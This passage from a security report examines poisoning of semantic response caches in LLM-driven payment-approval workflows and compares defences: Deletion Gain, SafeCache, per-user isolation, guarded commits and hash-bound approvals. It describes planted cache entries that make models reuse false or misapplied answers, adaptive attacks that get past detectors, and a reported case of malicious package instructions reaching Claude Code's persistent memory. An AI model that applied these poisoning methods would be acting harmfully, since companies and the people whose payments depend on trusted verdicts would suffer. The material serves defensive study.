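Both requests exceed the first threshold, the harmless one by more. Only Echo separates them, because "1945" appears in the stored answer and "please" does not. On requests with harmless instructions like this one, Deletion Gain alone rejected between 47.7% and 94.3% of good hits. The Answer Check reduced that to between 5.7% and 12.9%.

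The cache computes the embeddings of the shortened versions when it stores an entry, so checking a later hit takes only quick arithmetic. The check takes 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds and adds 11 to 104 kilobytes to each entry.

### The defences on the same attacks

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested their check and several others on about 2,400 planted entries, with each check set to reject about 5% of good hits. The last column shows how often the most successful of the three attacks still worked from start to finish.

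| Defence | Blocked, fluent text | Blocked, victim's question kept | Blocked, unrelated text | Added time per hit | Worst remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None | 48.6% |
| Perplexity of the request | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 78.7 ms | 78.8% |
| Perplexity of the answer | 40.8% | 54.6% | 47.6% | – | 46.1% |
| Three embedding models | 31.3% | 36.1% | 98.6% | 20.8 ms | 49.6% |
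| Secret salt | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | None | 27.6% |
| Model judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms | 23.6% |
| *LaCache* | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms | 44.9% |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.021 ms | 2.6% |

A higher threshold alone blocks nearly all attacks from unrelated text, so the perfect score for salting in that column is probably due more to the stricter threshold than to the salt.

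*LaCache* looks much weaker here than in its own paper, probably because these attacks plant wrong answers that resemble the right ones, such as a false date in an otherwise correct sentence. Its low block rate on fluent text somewhat understates its protection, though. Many of those attacks had failed to produce a wrong answer, and a check that compares answers should not reject a correct one. With *LaCache* in place, only 5.6% of the fluent attacks succeeded, compared with 30.0% without any defence and 0.6% with Deletion Gain.

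*LaCache* and the detector of Wu, Wang and colleagues each performed best in their own papers but did worse when another group tested them. Deletion Gain performed best in its own paper too, so some caution is sensible until others have tried to break it. Its results also depend on how many good cache hits the operator is willing to lose. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it blocked 57.9% of the fluent entries.

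Zhang, Yao and colleagues did test attackers who adapt to the defence:

| Adapted attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra content after the question | 42.0% | 0% |
| Extra content scattered through the question | 0% | 0% |
| Extra content repeated in several places | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Attacker knows the rules and sees the Deletion Gain scores | 26.2% | 2.5% |
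| Attacker knows the victim's exact question and tunes the text | 58.7% | 8.7% |

The attacker who knew the rules often got past the check, but usually with a request that no longer did any harm. Of 1,360 planted requests that the defence accepted, only 17 had produced the wrong answer. Disguising the extra content well enough to avoid detection generally also stopped it from affecting the model's answer.

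That trade-off protects factual questions but may not protect approvals, because a supplier who submits an honest $480 invoice adds nothing misleading. Suppose the cache deletes "$480" from the stored request, and the rest matches the $4,800 request slightly better. The Answer Check then looks for "480" in the stored answer. If that answer is just "approve", Echo is zero, the answer deletion loss is probably small, and the cache reuses the approval for the $4,800 request. If the answer included a rationale that mentioned $480, Echo would be 1 and the cache might reject the hit.

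The paper's test on ordinary traffic supports this concern. On the LM Arena prompts, 84.2% of cache hits were wrong without an attack, and the defence removed 30.6% of all hits. Some of the hits it removed were correct, so it must have caught only about 35% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 9% for the classification prompts and 3% for web searches. An approval reused for a larger invoice looks more like these accidental errors than like a planted false fact.

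### Comparing the conditions behind an answer

SafeCache (Pan and colleagues, November 2026) suits approvals better. It uses similarity only to find a candidate among the stored answers. It then uses fixed rules to list the conditions behind that answer, such as the user's authorisation, and checks whether they still hold for the new request.

For each of the M conditions behind the stored answer, the system finds the best match in the new request and gives it a score mᵢ between 0 and 1. The overall mismatch is the average shortfall:

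mismatch = (1/M) × Σ (1 − mᵢ)

Averaging can hide a decisive mismatch. If nine conditions match perfectly and the tenth, the bank account, doesn't match at all, the average mismatch is only 0.1. The system therefore also checks for explicit contradictions and never reuses an answer directly when it finds one. Removing this check cut the share of requests that received a valid cached answer from 40.2% to 31.9% and more than doubled the share of hits that were wrong.

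The system reuses the cached answer when the match is clear, has a model verify it when the match is plausible but uncertain, and otherwise generates a new one. The operator limits how often the system may call the verifier. When that limit is reached, the system generates a new answer rather than reusing an unverified one.

In a test built from 3,225 pairs of requests, between 0.18% and 0.42% of the hits were wrong, depending on the settings. For GPTCache, 10.4% to 21.2% of hits were wrong at thresholds from 0.90 down to 0.70. The estimated running time was 60% to 65% of that without a cache. None of the stress-test inputs based on the attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues triggered an unsafe reuse, but this was also true of one rival method with a strict threshold.

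A plain threshold of 0.99 did almost as well on the main test, with 0.8% wrong hits and a similar number of valid hits. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 hardly changed the number of valid hits, so most of the valid pairs probably had nearly identical wording, and real traffic may be harder.

With the most cautious settings, all of the system's wrong hits came from the verifier. It checked 50 stored answers that should not have been reused and accepted 9 of them. Sending uncertain cases straight to the main model eliminated these errors but lost about a third of the valid hits. For payments, that loss is probably worth accepting.

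In the 240 test cases where the user's authorisation might have changed, the cautious settings produced no wrong hits. Those cases include repeats of the same pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 240 distinct cases would be. Pan and colleagues also limit their claims to conditions that their rules can extract. The rules cover users, accounts and permissions but do not specifically mention payment amounts, so a company would have to add a rule for amounts itself, or the $4,800 request could still pass.

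### A separate cache for each user

Cache isolation limits whose answers a request can reuse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues write the rule for a semantic cache as

hit(k, u) if some stored entry i has uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

where k is the new request's key and u identifies the user or session. The identifier must match exactly, however similar the texts are. Writing the user's name into the text before the cache computes its embedding would not be enough. It would only shift the embedding slightly, as a salt does, and two long payment forms with different suppliers' names might still match.

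Isolating each user's cache entries prevents an entry planted by one user from reaching another. This would have stopped the trading and customer-service attacks, where the attacker and victims were unrelated users.

The price is fewer hits, because a semantic cache saves money mainly by reusing answers between users. None of the papers measures the loss, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose U users each send n equivalent requests while an entry is still stored. A shared cache runs the model once, and separate caches run it once per user:

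shared hit rate = 1 − 1 / (U × n)

isolated hit rate = 1 − 1 / n

If 100 users each ask the same question ten times, isolating their caches lowers the hit rate from 99.9% to 90%. If each user asks only once, the hit rate falls from 99% to zero. A short expiry time makes the second case more likely.

An approval workflow loses fewer useful cache hits than these figures suggest. The approval of one supplier's invoice is seldom valid for another's, so most of the lost hits would have reused an approval that did not apply. A moderation service loses more useful hits, because many people may post the same picture.

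Companies can also separate the cache by department or group instead of by individual, which lets users share more cached responses. Any member can still poison the cache for the rest of the group, so a group should contain only people who would trust one another's requests.

Separating the cache by user does not stop an applicant who submits both the request that fills the cache and the one that reuses its answer, since both belong to the same user. It also does not prevent accidental matches between invoices from the same supplier.

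Isolation also fails when a workflow sends everyone's requests through one service account (an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person), as the payment workflow does. To fix this, the workflow has to pass along an identifier for the supplier behind each request. The identifier should come from the supplier's login and not from a form field, where a dishonest supplier could type a competitor's name and plant an entry in the competitor's cache.

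## Rules for reusing an approval

An old approval can cover a new action if nothing that mattered to the decision has changed. A program can check this by comparing the relevant facts one by one, but a similarity score can't establish it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a decision cache that works this way. It stores human approvals with the evidence behind them, reuses an approval only on an exact match, and sends every miss to a person.

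The paper's examples are code changes, translations and writing suggestions, not payments. Under its rules, a model's "approve" also isn't equal to a person's. Every reused approval must trace back to a human decision or to an automatic rule that company policy allows. A model's verdict could presumably count only as part of such a rule, and the policy would have to state which cases the rule covers, which errors its checks can miss, and how to undo a mistake.

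### Three tests and a new record

The system reuses an earlier approval only if all of these hold:

1. The same version of the policy is in force.
2. The two requests have the same canonical form, a single standard way of writing a request, so that equivalent requests produce the same key.
3. The earlier reviewer's authority is sufficient for the new action and still current. The system can establish this with a proof that is valid now, with an authorisation whose dates cover the reuse, or by checking whether anyone has revoked the authority.

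A cache hit creates a new authorisation event. Its record holds a pointer to the original decision and hashes of the current evidence and action. A reused approval can't be the source of another one, so chains of copied approvals never form.

A separate program, the commit adapter, carries out the action. It first checks four things:

- The workflow went through the approval step that this kind of action requires.
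- The decision belongs to the policy version that the system fixed at the start of the transaction.
- The action is exactly the one in the approval record.
- Any reused or automatic decision passed its own tests.

If any check fails, the adapter blocks the action.

### A $900 bill and a $9,000 bill

Suppose the printing firm charges $900 a month to produce a newsletter. The March bill is over the company's $500 limit, so it goes to an employee who is authorized to approve up to $1,000, and the employee approves it. In April the firm sends one bill for $900 and another for $9,000.

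| Field in the key | Approved in March | April, $900 | April, $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, from the login | Printing firm | Same | Same |
| Bank account | Firm's usual account | Same | Same |
| Amount and currency | 900.00 USD | Same | **9,000.00 USD** |
| Contract | Newsletter | Same | Same |
| Policy version | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Result | – | Reuse the approval | Send to a person |

The key leaves out the invoice number and date, because a monthly bill would otherwise never match. But the invoice number still matters, because the firm could send the April bill twice. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule, the key must contain every input relevant to the decision, or a separate check must cover whatever it omits. Here, ordinary code has to confirm that the company hasn't already paid this invoice and that the contract allows another bill this month.

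If the developer forgot to include the amount, the $9,000 bill would match the March approval. The authority test would still stop it, because the employee's limit is $1,000. But if the finance director had approved the March bill, and could approve any sum, the $9,000 bill would pass all three tests. The adapter wouldn't catch the error, because the fresh record contains the hash of the new $9,000 payment and the action would match it.

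A key can also fail even when it contains the right field. The amounts "$900" and "900.00 USD" should have the same canonical form. A poorly written program might try to achieve this by deleting everything except the digits, but that turns both "$90.00" and "$9,000" into 9000, so an approval for $90 would also cover $9,000. Dropping the currency would also make 9,000 yen match 9,000 dollars. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this mistake over-broad canonicalisation. Their design doesn't prevent it, but its records help an investigator find it.

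When the company changes its policy, version 4 replaces version 3 and none of the old approvals match. This is safe but can create a lot of extra work. If the company has 200 recurring bills and each review takes three minutes, correcting a typo in the policy leads to ten hours of repeat reviews. The company can avoid this by giving a new version number only to changes that affect decisions.

A payment already under way keeps the policy version it started with, so the system never mixes two sets of rules. But a payment that began a minute before the company blocked a supplier could still go through. Checking the current list of blocked suppliers just before paying would prevent this.

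### How often old decisions matched new ones

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 past decisions from three public datasets, which covered reviews of code changes by AI agents, edits to machine translations for Wikipedia, and responses to a writing assistant's suggestions. For each decision, they looked for an earlier one with the same key and compared it with what the person had decided. They also tried adding rules that let some code changes and translations skip review.

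| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided, cache only | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Of those, decisions that differed from the person's | about 4% | about 32% | about 38% |
| Reviews avoided, cache and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Of those, decisions that differed from the person's | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

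Every cache match was exact, yet about a third of the reused translation decisions differed from the reviewer's. The choice of key probably explains part of this. For translations, the key contained the source text, the two languages and the policy version, but not the draft translation that the reviewer was judging. For writing suggestions, it contained the preceding text but not the suggestion. The code-review key included the proposed change and the results of automatic tests, and reused code-review decisions differed from the reviewer's far less often. Other differences between the datasets could also matter, and two people can reasonably edit the same sentence differently.

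The translation rule did worse than the cache. It let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure, and about 63% of the decisions it added differed from the human ones. Those checks couldn't detect clumsy wording, which people often corrected. The researchers used the system's records to trace the extra disagreements to this rule.

These results are a weak guide to payments. Disagreement with a reviewer isn't necessarily an error. The datasets contain no attacks and no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers could test the authority check only with invented credentials. The program that checks for missing approval steps made no mistakes on 999 plans, but the researchers had written all of them. They didn't compare the system with a working approval pipeline.

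### Caching facts and judging each request afresh

Most companies use a model to avoid sending every case to a person, so they may not want the full design. They can still stop caching verdicts. The workflow can instead cache the text of each policy version and the amount and payee that a model extracted from an invoice, with a SHA-256 hash of the original file as part of the key. A model then uses this information to decide each request afresh.

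This takes one model call per request, though a prefix cache can still reduce the computation needed to read the rules. It prevents an old "approve" from covering a new invoice, but it doesn't help if the stored fact is wrong. An invoice with hidden instructions might make the model extract $900 instead of $9,000, and the cache would repeat the error whenever the workflow checked that file again. The extraction key should also include the versions of the model and its instructions, or the workflow would keep reusing the old model's mistakes after switching to a better one.

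### Checks in ordinary code

A few lines of code can compare the amount with the spending limit, the bank account with the one on record, and the invoice number with earlier payments. These checks need only database lookups, not model calls, and would have stopped the $4,800 payment in the earlier example whatever the cache returned. They should run on the same data that the workflow sends to the bank. If the code checks the amount on the scan but pays the amount on the form, a supplier can make the two differ and get an unchecked amount paid.

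The burden is mostly human work, since somebody has to maintain the rules and handle honest suppliers who have changed banks. Fixed limits also give suppliers a reason to split their bills. A supplier could turn a $9,000 claim into nineteen invoices under $500, so the code also needs to check each supplier's monthly total. Code can't check vaguer criteria, such as whether a dinner had a business purpose, so a poisoned verdict could still do harm there.

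OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, recommends a similar division of work in its AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist of testable requirements. An earlier draft of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires application logic or a policy engine, "never" the model, to make all access-control decisions. It also calls for checking each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs.

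### Binding an approval to one action

The same draft requires a signature that ties each approval to the exact details of the action, the requester and the context. Each approval also needs an expiry time and a unique number that prevents a second use. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly limit an approval to "one exact intent", so the approval ends if the details change. They also recommend another check just before the action.

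For the $900 bill, the workflow would hash the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number, and sign the approval together with that hash. Before paying, the payment program would recompute the hash from the data it was about to send to the bank. If the amount had changed to $9,000, the hashes would differ and the program would refuse to pay.

The workflow has to add the request's hash to the approval record and sign the record when the model or person makes the decision. If it instead takes an "approve" from the cache and signs it together with a new request, the signature is valid even though no model or person approved that request. When the hash is recorded at the time of the decision, an approval from March carries the hash of the March bill, and the payment program rejects it for any other bill.

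Hashing and signing take far less time than a model call. It takes more time for someone to reapprove a payment when a detail changes for a good reason, such as a corrected account number. Short expiry times make reapproval more frequent, since a 24-hour approval given on Friday afternoon expires before Monday.

Binding doesn't stop collisions in the prefix or image cache, because the model still produces a new verdict in those cases and the workflow signs it with the correct hash.

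It also fails if the agent can pay without going through the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore want only the commit adapter to hold the credential for the action, and note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials. In a setup AWS describes, the approval app holds the credentials and reviewers work through the app. A company could also give the adapter short-lived credentials valid for a single action, or block the agent's network access to the bank.

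### Turning the cache off for large payments

A workflow can skip every cache for payments above a set amount and for irreversible actions. If 50 of 1,000 payments qualify, this adds at most 50 model calls. Having an employee review those payments too, at five minutes each, would take about four hours.

Ordinary code should decide which requests bypass the cache, because a poisoned verdict or a wrongly extracted amount could otherwise keep a large payment on the cached route. The bypass should cover storage as well as lookup. GPTCache's option to skip a lookup still stores the new answer, so the cache could later return a large payment's approval for a smaller payment that doesn't bypass it.

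The prefix and image caches need separate settings. On a vLLM server, the workflow can give each important request its own random salt, which prevents reuse of earlier computation. The model then has to process the whole prompt again, but that is little extra work to protect a $9,000 payment. Attackers can still target smaller payments or try to deceive the model or the employee directly.

### Wrong verdicts under correct keys

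Even a cache with a perfect key repeats wrong decisions. Suppose a model approves 5% of forged bills from a fake supplier, and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who keeps resubmitting a bill with small changes that alter the key needs 20 attempts on average to get it approved. If the key allows monthly reuse, the approved version can then go through every month until the cache entry expires, whereas without a response cache, next month's bill would again have only a 5% chance of approval.

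The company should count refusals, since nineteen failed attempts are a warning sign. It can also send a random share of cache hits for a fresh decision. Rechecking one hit in twenty gives up 5% of the savings, but a false approval reused twelve times would have a 54% chance of avoiding every recheck (0.95^12). A shorter expiry time limits the damage more predictably but requires more model calls or reviews.

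Guarded commits don't solve this problem either. As Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, their checks establish that an approval is valid under the policy, not that the person or rule made the right decision.

### OWASP's guidance on memory and caches

OWASP's best-known lists don't treat response caches as a separate risk. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories in OWASP's 2026 list, which include excessive agency and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, but none named for caches. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can do. That advice suits approval workflows well, whatever causes a bad verdict.

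OWASP's separate list for agents (December 2025) includes the category Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (OWASP, 2026), by the category's co-lead, illustrates it with a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code. After a user copied a code project and approved installing a package, malicious instructions from the package reached the agent's permanent memory. They could then influence its work in other projects, even after a restart. The post recommends checking stored context as carefully as credentials, but doesn't mention response caches.

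OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) defines memory as information from an agent's earlier runs or steps, including the tools it called and what it retrieved. This definition arguably covers a cached tool result, but it fits a cached verdict less well because the software acts on the verdict without giving it to the model.

Some of the usual defences for memory would also help a cache. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists checks on new content, separation by user, scores based on where information came from, removal of unverified entries over time, and human review. Expiry and separation by user carry over directly. Checking new content would do little against a supplier whose first invoice is honest.

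OWASP's 2026 guide to data security appears to address response caches. According to *AI Data Protection in 2026*, a summary by the consultancy Elevate, the guide advises against reusing cached responses across users or sessions if they contain material that users submitted or the system retrieved. It also recommends partitioning stored key-value states. This advice seems intended to prevent data leaks, since the guide's list of risks in *GenAI Data Security Initiative* includes "Cross-Context & Multi-User Conversation Bleed".

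Taken literally, though, the rule would also protect the payment workflow. Every request contains details from a supplier, so the workflow couldn't reuse a verdict in a later session. This would stop a supplier from using one invoice's approval for another if each form submission counted as a new session, but not if a session lasted as long as the supplier stayed logged in.

The draft requirements for agents go further. Their basic measures for every AI system include blocking financial transfers until the software has received and verified a person's explicit approval. The payment workflow in this example, which releases money when a model answers "approve", would fail that requirement even without a cache. A reused human approval might also fail it, because nobody explicitly approved the new payment. Version 1.0 of the standard changed the wording and numbering of at least one requirement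 in that chapter, so a company should check the final text before relying on either conclusion.
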